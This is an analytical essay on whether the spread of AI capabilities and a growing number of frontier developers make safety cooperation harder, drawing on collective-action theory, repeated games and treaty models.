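# The spread of AI capabilities and the growing number of frontier developers as a threat to cooperation

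## What counts as a frontier AI developer, and what would developers and states have to agree on?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. A few companies build it, nearly all of them in the United States and China. That small number has often reassured people who hope for agreements on safe development, because a few companies can meet in one room, watch one another and notice who breaks a promise. The economist Mancur Olson gave the general form of this argument in 1965. But other developers match a leading model within months, and some publish the result for anyone to download. Because of this capability diffusion, the group of frontier developers may not stay small enough for agreement to look feasible.

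Whether it does depends on who the newcomers are and on what the parties are trying to agree about.

### The basic terms

The *frontier* is the highest level of general capability that any publicly available model has reached. As of early December 2026, the most capable such model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on 3 December using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models of different dates, and Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. It also holds the record on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The leading companies have stronger models in-house. Anthropic has disclosed three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last scores well above Fable 5.2, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心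 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

A *frontier developer* is an organisation whose best model is at or very close to the frontier, such as Anthropic. A *near-frontier developer* is one whose best model matches where the frontier was at some point in roughly the past year. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, fits this description, since its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the same index.

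*Lag* expresses that difference in points as time. Raschka counts the days since a public proprietary model first reached the follower's score. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was 93 days on 3 December, up from 64 when Moonshot released the model in early November, because lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Lag also varies by skill, so a developer can be near the frontier on an overall index but much further behind in the ability that worries a government. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best downloadable models about four months behind in general and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, and found it significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

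Kimi also illustrates *open weights*. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A developer that publishes them lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter the model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but held back the weights until later that month. Until then, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Open source requires more than open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Someone who downloads such a model can change it but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

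The last term is *compute*, the computing capacity developers use to train and run AI. Training compute is a count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) calls compute a critical ingredient at every stage. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can count a model's training compute before the model exists. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train one. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that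 year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations. The strongest Claude models may still have used more, as a commenter pointed out in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Even so, a compute threshold can exclude a model whose abilities place it at the frontier, so "frontier" is best defined by capability.

### Three meanings of "more actors"

Someone who says that the number of AI actors is growing may have any of three populations in mind.

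The smallest group consists of *leaders*, the organisations that can build a model more capable than any before it. The group is small because few organisations have enough money and chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists five companies as the largest frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The list is better read as showing which companies have the means to build a leading model, since having a lot of compute does not prove that a company has built one.

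*Followers* can reproduce a leader's advance some months later, often at lower cost. They may do their own research, learn from published work, or train on a stronger model's outputs (called distillation). Moonshot and Amazon are both followers. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, but the company has enough resources that it could plausibly become a leader.

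*Downloaders* could not train a competitive model but can run or modify one that somebody else has released. Nobody has a count of them, but they include universities, small firms, hobbyists, criminals and the governments of countries without an AI industry. They do nothing to advance the frontier, but they can do harm with the models they have. In a controlled test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Anyone who can download the model and pay that sum is therefore a potential threat to Firefox users.

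A single open-weight release can add a great many downloaders, a few followers who build on it, and no leaders.

### What cooperation could consist of

Proposals for cooperation on AI safety range from sharing information to stopping development, and they require different participants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general rule that shared standards and information exchanges work only to the extent that they cover the actors and activities relevant to the hazard, though the rules need not be identical everywhere.

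**Limits on speed** would be the most demanding commitment. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits", under which each laboratory would commit not to take its models past a certain level until its ability to understand and monitor them had reached a set milestone. One measure of that level would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but objected that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

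In an older design, the pause begins only if a model fails a test. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) summarises this scheme, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. The other developers learn of the failure and stop similar work too. Researchers then investigate, and everyone resumes once the safeguards meet agreed thresholds.

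Every leader has to take part in either arrangement, because any leader that carries on becomes the frontier. A follower's participation matters more the smaller its lag, and downloaders' participation hardly matters. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, imagines a system that needs six more months of safety work after everything else is finished. If the leaders stopped for those six months, a follower three months behind that kept up its pace would catch up halfway through the pause and be ahead by the end. So either that follower has to join or the pause has to be shorter than its lag.

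**Common safety standards** would set the tests a model must pass and the safeguards it must have. Two companies can make a start, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models. Maintaining a minimum standard across the whole market requires the leaders and any follower close enough to win their customers, because a developer that skips the tests can release sooner and charge less. Most major AI companies adhere to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes it as contested, non-binding and exposed to geopolitical pressure. SB 53 is narrower and reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with revenues above $500 million. The statute also states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks later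 and may require further legislation.

**Withholding dangerous models** works only if everyone able to release the same capability agrees to it. If four laboratories withhold a model that can design weapons and a fifth publishes the weights of an equivalent one, the four have only delayed the capability's spread. An agreement therefore needs both leaders and followers, and the followers' consent becomes more urgent as the lag between them shrinks. Once weights are public, any further agreement has to cover the people who download them and the services that distribute them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) accordingly calls for coordination on releases, permissions, records and responsibilities at every stage from development to use.

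**Sharing incident reports** is the least demanding of the four. Two developers who tell each other about accidents and near-misses both learn something, even if others don't take part, and each developer that joins adds to what they know. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues more generally that even partial coordination reduces uncertainty among willing actors about how the others will respond. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement on sharing information. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, none of which is Chinese. California law requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It only encourages reports for models below the compute threshold, so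 an accident involving a modified copy of an open model may go unreported.

States are involved in all four because a company's promise binds only that company, and only for as long as it chooses. Governments can make a standard compulsory for every developer on their territory, but their laws can also hinder cooperation. American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit output, and Felstead warns that a contract among laboratories to pause development might count as one, whereas a company that pauses on its own runs little risk. The obstacle to agreement between states is willingness. Chatham House judges that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give third parties access to confidential weights. The difficulty between these two governments does not come from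 the number of parties involved.

### Collective goods and free riding

A collective good is a benefit that reaches every member of a group, whether or not they contributed to it. Suppose five companies are each about to release a powerful model, and a serious accident with any one of the models would bring public anger and emergency laws down on all five companies. One company spends three months on extra testing. The lower risk of an accident benefits its four rivals as much as itself, but it alone pays for the testing and loses customers during the delay. A rival that skips the testing and still benefits from the lower risk is free riding. If all five try to free ride, none of them tests, and each is worse off than if all had.

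Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call the result a race to the bottom on safety. They treat it as a collective action problem in which everyone would gain from cooperating, but each expects to do better by defecting. They use "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies can cooperate while competing over everything else. States face the same temptation to defect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that countries benefit when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would rather keep their own advantages.

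### The claim as a chain

The worry about diffusion joins these pieces together:

1. Capabilities spread from the first developer that has them to others.
2. The spread raises the number of actors whose conduct matters to an agreement.
3. A larger number makes an agreement harder to reach.
4. A larger number also makes it harder to keep.

Bostrom set out an early version of this worry when most AI research was published openly. He argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, more teams will have nearly state-of-the-art systems, and the more such teams there are, the harder it is for all of them to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom. He also argued that, by chance alone, a large enough pool will probably include at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. That would be true even if talking to a hundred teams were as easy as talking to three. Dasdan's working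 paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) puts the worry in game-theoretic terms. As the number of players grows, each one benefits less from its own restraint, while the temptation to defect stays the same. Dasdan also expects AI to be harder to govern than nuclear weapons were, partly because the barriers to entry are low.

The spread of AI capabilities does not necessarily increase the number of parties that must agree to limit the speed of AI development. The newcomers may all be downloading models that others trained, in which case the limit would work without them. They may depend on copying the leaders, so that a pause by the leaders would slow them too. Or they may be companies whose government can sign a treaty on their behalf, so that fifty developers in two countries would count as two parties.

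The number of developers may also matter less to reaching agreement than the third link implies. Askell and colleagues name five things that help companies cooperate: trust, large shared gains from cooperation, small losses for a company that shows restraint when others don't, small gains for one that exploits others' restraint, and large shared losses if everyone defects. The number of companies is not one of the five. It could still affect them, for instance by eroding trust, but that has to be shown case by case. Whether an agreement lasts depends largely on whether a holdout, an actor that stays outside it, can undo what the members achieve. A single holdout can defeat a policy of withholding, but members can keep exchanging incident reports however many actors stay outside.

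The spread of AI capabilities may change how much developers gain by coming first, as well as how many developers there are. In Askell and colleagues' account, companies race because coming first brings an advantage, and they have less reason to cut corners when that advantage is weak. If fast followers reduce the advantage, diffusion could make restraint easier. Bostrom expects close competition to make restraint harder, because a leader with close rivals cannot pause without losing its lead.

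## Why did Olson expect small groups to cooperate more easily?

The belief that larger numbers make agreement harder owes most to *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965). Olson argued that people with a common interest usually would not act on it, even if all of them were rational and knew what the group stood to gain. Social scientists of the time commonly assumed that they would. A farmer who wants a tariff on imported crops will free ride on the lobby that campaigns for it, since his dues alone are unlikely to change the outcome. A group could overcome this problem if someone coerced or rewarded its members individually, as governments do with taxes, or if the group was small.

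### When one member will pay for everyone

In a small group, a member will provide a collective good alone if its share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost. If V is the benefit to the group, F is the fraction of it that goes to one member, and C is the cost, that member has reason to provide the good when F × V > C, or equivalently F > C/V.

If a good costs 10 and is worth 30 to the group, C/V is one third, so any member who gets more than a third of the benefit has reason to pay the whole cost. If two members split the benefit equally, each gets 15 and would gain 5 even after paying for the good alone. With three members, each gets 10 and would break even. With four, each gets 7.5 and would lose 2.5 by paying alone, so nobody pays, although the four together would gain 20 from having the good.

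If the shares are unequal, with one of the four getting 15 and the other three getting 5 each, the large member pays and the others ride free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it could help explain why large countries bear so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations. He later wrote in *Increasing the Incentives for International Cooperation* (1971) that collective goods must have a "starring role" in any adequate theory of the subject.

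Even a group that provides the good will usually provide too little of it. Suppose a second unit would also cost 10 and would add 16 to the total benefit. The pair would gain 6 by buying it, but each member would get only 8, so neither will spend 10 on it. Olson expected this shortfall in nearly every kind of group and thought it would grow with the number of members.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

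Olson classified groups by their members' incentives to contribute. A *privileged* group has at least one member who would gain by paying the whole cost, like the pair in the example. In an *intermediate* group, no member would pay the whole cost alone, but there are few enough members to notice whether the others contribute, and to respond. The four equal members could be such a group. They might agree to pay 2.5 each and gain 5 each, or they might all hold out for a better deal and get nothing. Olson considered the outcome indeterminate.

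A *latent* group is so large that nobody would notice if one member stopped contributing. If a thousand people split the benefit of 30, each gets 0.03. According to this theory, such a group will get nothing without *selective incentives*, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member contributed. Trade unions are the standard example, since many have made membership a condition of employment.

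Five or even twenty frontier developers are far from being a latent group, because each follows the others' releases closely. So the theory doesn't imply that an agreement among twenty must fail. The many people who download open models, however, are a latent group, because one person's careful use makes no visible difference to the rest.

Three separate reasons lie behind the claim that larger groups do worse:

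- **Smaller shares.** Each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit, so fewer members, or small sets of members, have reason to pay.
- **Less noticeable contributions.** Members have less reason to expect that anyone will respond to what they do.
- **Higher organising costs.** Somebody has to find the members, bargain over who pays what and run whatever body they set up. The cost per member may fall as the group grows, but the total rises, and the group must meet a good part of it before it gets anything at all.

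The book's evidence varies in quality. Olson cites the sociologist John James, who found that in one large bank the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while the others averaged 14. A secretary at the bank explained that committees should be small to get action and larger to get points of view. This is decent evidence that large meetings are cumbersome, which concerns the difficulty of organising, but it has little bearing on whether people contribute less when their share of the benefit shrinks.

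### When the members do not have to divide the benefit

If every member instead enjoys the full 15, whatever the size of the group, the good is worth 30 to a pair, 60 to a group of four and 1,500 to a group of a hundred. Any member would still gain 5 by paying the whole bill. A member's fraction of the benefit, F, falls to 1/n in a group of n members, but C/V falls just as fast, to 10/(15n), so F exceeds C/V at every n. If each member gets only 7.5 regardless of size, nobody will pay alone in a group of two or of two hundred. In both cases, the size of the group doesn't affect whether a member will pay alone.

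Economists call a good *rival* if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Olson made a similar distinction between *exclusive* and *inclusive* goods. The high price that a cartel maintains is an exclusive good, because buyers will take only so much at that price and each sale by a newcomer is lost to another seller. Cartels therefore fear newcomers. A tax cut won by lobbying is an inclusive good, so lobbies welcome new members. But Olson applied his conclusion that small groups cooperate more easily to both kinds of good.

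Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, showed that this was a mistake. As a group grows, the total amount of an exclusive good falls, but the total amount of an inclusive one rises. When a newcomer contributes to an inclusive good, the existing members can cut back. But they are also better off, because they now get free some of what they used to pay for. They spend part of that gain on more of the good, so they cut back by less than the newcomer adds. The result requires that people want more of the good as they become richer, and that each takes the others' contributions as given.

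Olson had already given a partial answer in a footnote. He granted that a large group might get a little of a good whose cost stays constant as people join, but said the amount would be "incredibly suboptimal". In the example, a second unit worth 8 to each member of a group of a hundred would bring 800 in benefits for a cost of 10, yet nobody would buy it. Chamberlin's result therefore refutes the claim that larger groups get less, but not the claim that they fall further short of what would be best for them. If the good is protection from an accident, the first claim is arguably more important, because the risk depends on how much protection there is, not on how far it falls short of the best amount.

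The footnote also makes an empirical assumption, that the goods large groups want cost too much for any one member to bear. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) disputed this in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*. They began with a case where a larger group does make a good harder to provide. The members of a university department have to share all its computer terminals, and a terminal costs $500. In a department of ten, buying one improves the buyer's own access by a tenth, so a buyer would have to value full access at more than $5,000 to justify the purchase. In a department of a hundred, the figure is $50,000. Here the cost of the good rises in proportion to the number of people who use it.

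Oliver and Marwell argued that few collective goods have costs like that. Connecting a computer centre to an international network, for example, costs the same however many people work there. Suppose one user in a hundred has both the interest and the money to pay the fee. A centre with 10 users has about a 10% chance of containing such a person, a centre with 100 has about a 60% chance, and a centre with 1,000 is almost certain to have one. Larger groups may even need fewer contributors. If each user is willing to give $5, raising $125 takes 25 people. If the average is the same but a few users are unusually generous, it takes 15 people in a group of 100 and only 7 in a group of 10,000, because the larger group contains more of the very generous users.

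These calculations fix in advance how much each person will give, but a person who would pay if necessary may still wait to see whether somebody else will. Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, includes this situation, the *volunteer's dilemma*, among the forms that a collective-good problem can take. Suppose that the members in the earlier example, who each get 15 if anyone pays 10, cannot talk to one another. Paying brings a guaranteed gain of 5, while waiting brings 15 if someone else pays and nothing otherwise. If every member pays with the same probability, and none can do better by changing it, the chance that all the others wait must be two thirds. Nobody then pays 44% of the time in a pair and 58% of the time in a group of four, and the figure approaches 67% as the group grows.

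Adding members to a group does some harm to cooperation even when no member's benefit shrinks. But the harm levels off as the group grows, and it comes from a lack of coordination that members might fix by talking to each other.

*Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1991) reports laboratory experiments with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people. The results contradicted the common view that larger groups do worse. The experiments are a useful check on the theory, but participants did not risk losing a business to someone who contributed nothing.

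Olson (2008) kept to his original position in *collective action*, an entry in an economics dictionary. He argued that the incentive to act declines steadily as a group grows, because each of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit of acting, while each of a million gets a millionth. The fractions are right, but a member who would gain 15 by contributing 10 doesn't need to know what fraction of the total benefit the 15 is.

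### When effort becomes more expensive

The example also treats every unit of effort as equally burdensome. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) drops that assumption. In its model, several groups compete for a prize, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the groups' total effort. The paper uses α for the percentage by which the burden of an extra unit of effort rises when a member's effort rises by 1%, and θ for the fraction of a member's benefit that would not shrink if the group grew. A larger group has the better chance of winning whenever θ is greater than 1 − α.

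If α is above 1, that condition holds even for a prize that the winners must divide completely, because a large group can spread the work. Suppose the burden of working is the square of the hours worked. One person who works ten hours bears a burden of 100, whereas ten people who work an hour each bear a total burden of 10. Olson's result holds for groups of every size only if each extra unit of effort is no more burdensome than the last and the prize is wholly divisible.

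Olson's best defence is another result from Esteban and Ray's model. When the winners must divide the whole prize, members of larger groups each end up with less, even if their group wins more often. A company deciding whether to join a group will care about how much it stands to get. Esteban and Ray also leave out the cost of organising the group.

Their argument applies only partly to AI developers. It works well for tasks that companies can share, such as building a common set of safety tests, where ten companies can each do a tenth. A pause is harder to divide, because ten companies that take turns stopping for a month do not produce a ten-month pause. Sharing the burden would be valuable, since a short delay may hurt a company little and a long one a great deal.

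### The smallest subgroup that gains by acting alone

In the earlier example of four members who get 7.5 each, none would pay alone, but two could split the bill, pay 5 each and come out 2.5 ahead, even if the other two did nothing. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Olson thanked as his most helpful critic, and the political scientist Russell Hardin, in *Collective Action* (1982), both drew attention to the size of the smallest subgroup whose members gain by acting together whatever everyone else does. This number is usually written *k*, and a privileged group is one where *k* is 1.

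Taylor (1987), in *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'*, sets out Hardin's version of the problem. Each member can contribute one unit, and each unit contributed produces a benefit of r, which all N members divide equally. A member who contributes alone gets back r/N, and so loses if N is larger than r. But if k members contribute together, each gets back kr/N, and they gain if k is larger than N/r. In the running example r is 3, so the subgroup has to include more than a third of the members.

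| Members | Each member's benefit if they divide 30 | k | Each member's benefit if all enjoy 15 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 34 | 15 | 1 |

Adding members to a group raises k only when the members divide the benefit among themselves. Hardin concluded that a group's size has no necessary connection to its capacity to act. Even a large group can be privileged, and even a group of two can be unable to act.

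A subgroup that could act may still fail to. In the group of four, the two who contribute each gain 2.5 after their contribution, while the two who do nothing each gain 7.5, so everyone would rather be outside the subgroup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that the subgroup therefore has its own collective action problem, made worse by the feeling that the others are getting away with something. Taylor adds that several such subgroups may exist side by side and obstruct one another. A group of four contains 6 possible pairs, while a group of ten contains 210 possible subgroups of four, each of which can wait for another to act.

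Olson accepted that a subset might provide the good, but argued that the larger the group, the harder it is to find and organise even a subset. Its members will also keep bargaining with the rest in the hope that they will contribute too. Oliver and Marwell answer that the people with the most money and the strongest interest in a cause often know one another already. That is certainly true of the leading American AI companies, which have had a common forum for years, but it is less true of American and Chinese companies.

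### A catastrophe that would harm everyone

Safety from a worldwide catastrophe is an almost entirely non-rival good. If a sixth company begins to build frontier models, the first five have no less to lose from a disaster than before. Olson's argument that each member's share of a benefit shrinks as the group grows therefore fails here. A company that publishes a better way to test models protects its rivals as well as itself at no extra cost, and a larger field has more companies that might do this.

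Developers also want customers, though, and customers are a rival good. This makes a limit on speed resemble a cartel, because a developer that stays outside can take the business that the members give up. Olson observed that groups seeking an exclusive good want as few members as possible but need nearly all of them to take part, since a single outsider can capture everything the others gain by their restraint. But he noted that an agreement can survive an outsider whose costs rise steeply as it expands, because that outsider cannot take much. A holdout that is short of chips might be in that position.

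The prospects are worse if one careless developer can cause the catastrophe by itself. Economists call safety of this kind a *weakest-link* good. Suppose each developer must spend 10 to be careful, and each gains 15 if all are careful and nothing if even one is not. No developer can free-ride, because one that skips the precautions loses the benefit too. If each were sure the others would be careful, all would be. Taylor calls this an Assurance game and expects rational players to cooperate in it because they all prefer that outcome.

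But developers are not sure that the others will be careful. Suppose each believes that any other developer has a 90% chance of being careful, independently of the rest. With one other developer, the expected benefit of care is 0.9 × 15, or 13.5, which is above the cost of 10. With three others it is 10.9, and with four it is 9.8, which is below the cost. Adding a fifth developer therefore leads the other four to give up on care, although it takes nothing from them. In this example, k is always the whole group. Assuming independence makes the decline steeper than it would be if, for instance, one law bound all five.

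When a group needs every member to participate, any member can also refuse to join without concessions. Olson thought such a holdout could ask for most of the gain. An AI developer that held out would be threatening to create a risk that it also faces, so the threat is believable mainly from a developer that thinks the danger is small.

Olson's argument from noticeability needs restating for AI, because in a weakest-link problem any one member's failure is enough to defeat the group's effort, so no contribution is negligible. Contributions may become harder to observe as the number of developers grows, but Olson defined noticeability by what members know about one another, which depends on their arrangements as well as their number. Taylor warns that even a perfectly visible contribution may not be worth making unless it leads others to contribute in return. Such conditional cooperation is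 harder in larger groups, and Taylor thinks this is the effect of size to take most seriously. However, it depends on repeated dealings, which Olson's one-off calculation leaves out.

Organising a group takes work under all of these assumptions. Five developers form 10 pairs and twenty form 190, and each pair may need to settle its suspicions. A common forum can reduce the work, and in a 1971 appendix Olson allowed that a trusted leader can save a group much of the bargaining. But how fast the work grows depends on how many parties the task requires. Two or three companies could pay for a shared method of testing models, whoever else entered the field. If the aim is to ensure that no developer anywhere is careless, each new one is another party to find, persuade and check.

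## What happens to monitoring, punishment and membership as parties are added?

In Olson's theory, a contribution is a one-off decision. But laboratories and governments deal with each other for years, so a party that breaks an agreement now may lose by it later, and that prospect can sustain an agreement that no court enforces. Political scientists call this *cooperation under anarchy*, where anarchy means only that no authority has power over the parties.

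*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) argued that cooperation between governments becomes harder as the number of parties rises. One reason is that terms are harder to find. Only two governments had to understand each other to avoid nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, whereas in 1914 many governments would have had to work out who mattered and what each wanted. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, cannot tell cheating from compliance, or is too weak at home to respond to cheating.

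Punishment also becomes harder to target. If two prisoners have agreed to stay silent and one confesses, the other can retaliate by confessing next time, and only the cheat suffers. Among twenty prisoners, one confession may get them all convicted, so retaliation also hurts the eighteen who kept their word, and they may then retaliate too. In the essay that closed the same issue of *World Politics*, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane added that the parties may be unable to identify the cheat, and that each may leave the burden of punishing to others.

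Cooperation can also fail for reasons other than the number of parties. Oye pointed out that if one side prefers an arms race to arms control, the two sides have no shared gain for an agreement to protect, and better monitoring will not create one.

### How patient the parties have to be

Hardin's contribution game, played repeatedly, gives a sense of how much the number of parties matters. In each round, each of n parties can contribute one unit, which produces a benefit of r that all n share equally. If r is 1.5 and everyone contributes, each party gets back 1.5, a gain of 0.5. A party that contributes nothing while the others do gains r(n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 in a group of five. But suppose the others respond by never contributing again.

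The *discount factor*, δ, is the value a party puts on a payoff in the next round, as a fraction of the same payoff now. Steady cooperation is worth (r − 1)/(1 − δ) in total, while cheating brings r(n − 1)/n once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (n − r) / (r(n − 1)).

The table gives this threshold for r = 1.5, along with two variations. In one, a cheat collects the benefit for four rounds before the others react. In the other, the members do not have to divide the benefit, so each unit contributed brings every member 0.75, however many members there are.

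| Parties | Divided benefit | Divided benefit, slow detection | Undivided benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

With a divided benefit, the threshold rises by 0.25 as the number of parties grows from two to five, but by only 0.07 as it grows from five to twenty. It never exceeds 1/r, or 0.67. Most of the harm therefore comes from the first few additions and has already occurred in a field with five leaders.

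The discount factor δ must reflect both how much a developer discounts the future and the chance that the game ends. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year would have an annual discount factor of about 0.91 if the game were certain to continue, well above the threshold of 0.65. But a developer that sees a 40% chance of somebody winning the race outright before the next round has a discount factor of at most 0.6, which is enough for cooperation among five parties but not among twenty.

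If the benefit is not divided among members, the threshold falls as the group grows, because a member who cheats loses the contributions of more people. Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, found a similar result in a more general model, where the required discount factor approaches zero if the level of provision stays fixed. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) let members be temporarily unable to contribute, and found that extra members help cooperation in small groups and hurt it in large ones. Models of repeated interaction thus support the same conclusion as Olson's critics, that adding members harms cooperation mainly when the newcomers take a share of the benefit.

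### When the parties cannot see clearly

Slow detection matters more than the number of parties in this game. For a group of five, adding fifteen parties raises the threshold by 0.07, while letting a cheat collect for four rounds instead of one raises it by 0.29. Some promises are much easier to check than others. Rivals see a public release the same day, but they may not learn for months that a company has exceeded an agreed limit inside its own data centre.

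Adding parties does the most harm through mistaken accusations. Suppose each honest party has a 2% chance per round of appearing to cheat, and that one mistake ends cooperation for good. A group of five gets through a round without a mistake 90% of the time, and a group of twenty 67% of the time. Each party must multiply its discount factor, δ, by that chance of survival. If δ is 0.95, the product is 0.86 for five parties, well above the threshold of 0.58. For twenty it is 0.63, just below the threshold of 0.65. With 22 or more parties, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. A shorter punishment would reduce the damage from mistakes, but it would also deter cheating less.

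Even when cooperation could last, each party needs to expect the others to cooperate. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) isolated this problem in a laboratory by setting the payoffs so that cooperation required the same patience in groups of every size. Participants still cooperated 57% of the time in pairs and only 13% in groups of nine. Groups of two and three learned to cooperate more as the session went on, but larger groups did not and hardly ever reached full cooperation.

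The researchers attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do. If each other player has a 50% chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them do is 1 in 2 in a pair and 1 in 256 in a group of nine. The participants played anonymously, in games that averaged about a minute, and could see how many others were cooperating but not who. Frontier developers know one another and can talk, so group size probably affects them less.

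### Why stable treaties may be small

Another weakness of permanent retaliation is that nobody may want to carry it out. If one of five parties cheats, the other four each lose 0.5 a round by refusing to cooperate ever again. They would do better to forgive the cheat and resume cooperating, and a party that foresees this is less deterred from cheating. The economist Scott Barrett argued in the 1990s that treaties therefore have to be *self-enforcing*. No member should gain by leaving or cheating, and members should prefer to carry out the punishments they threaten.

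*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) examines a milder punishment, in which the cheat makes amends by contributing alone for a round. In the five-party game above, each of the other four would get 0.3 from the cheat's contribution but 0.5 by forgiving at once, so they forgive. In a group of three, each of the other two gets 0.5 either way, so the threat is just credible. Three is therefore the largest group that can sustain full cooperation when r is 1.5. If r were 1.1, a group of eleven could sustain it, but each party would gain only 0.1 a round.

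Barrett proved that, in this kind of game, no other credible punishment sustains full cooperation among more parties. Large groups can therefore cooperate fully only when they gain little by it. In one of the paper's examples, a treaty can keep 150 countries cooperating, but each bears a cost of 149 for a benefit of 150.

Countries can also decline to join a treaty. Barrett's report for the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, considers ten identical countries that can each reduce pollution. Members do what is best for the members as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Without a treaty, each country gets a payoff of 3,800. Once two countries have joined, an outsider gets 4,600 and would get the same as a third member, so Barrett assumes that it joins. With three members, an outsider gets 6,200 but would get only 5,600 by joining, so no more countries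 join.

The three members raise the world's total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, whereas full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. Under the same formulas, a three-country treaty achieves all of the possible gain when there are only three countries, 45% when there are five, 12% when there are ten and 3% when there are twenty. The percentage falls even though the treaty's gain grows as more countries enjoy the cleaner air, because the gain from full cooperation grows much faster.

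These results rest on the strong assumptions that countries are identical, that they can see what the others do, and that members can punish an outsider only by doing less of the common task, which hurts the members too. The number three also depends on the shape of the costs and benefits. With other shapes in the FAO report, stable treaties have anywhere from no members to every country. Osmani and Tol object that models of this kind cannot explain treaties that nearly every country has joined, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Barrett answers that the protocol restricts trade with countries outside it, a punishment the basic model leaves out.

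Barrett also tried assuming that every country keeps the promises it signs. In the basic case, this assumption did not enlarge the group that could cooperate fully, because any threat strong enough to stop a member from leaving is also strong enough to stop it from cheating. On this account, getting parties to join is a bigger problem than keeping them from cheating.

Barrett applied the theory only to states. Companies can sign contracts that courts will enforce, if the law allows the agreement. If the law forbids it, they cannot openly meet to renegotiate, so they may be less tempted to forgive cheating.

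### Weakest links and best shots

In the repeated games above, everyone's contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods work differently. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only the smallest amount that any member provides. With a best-shot good, everyone gets the largest amount, as when several guns fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

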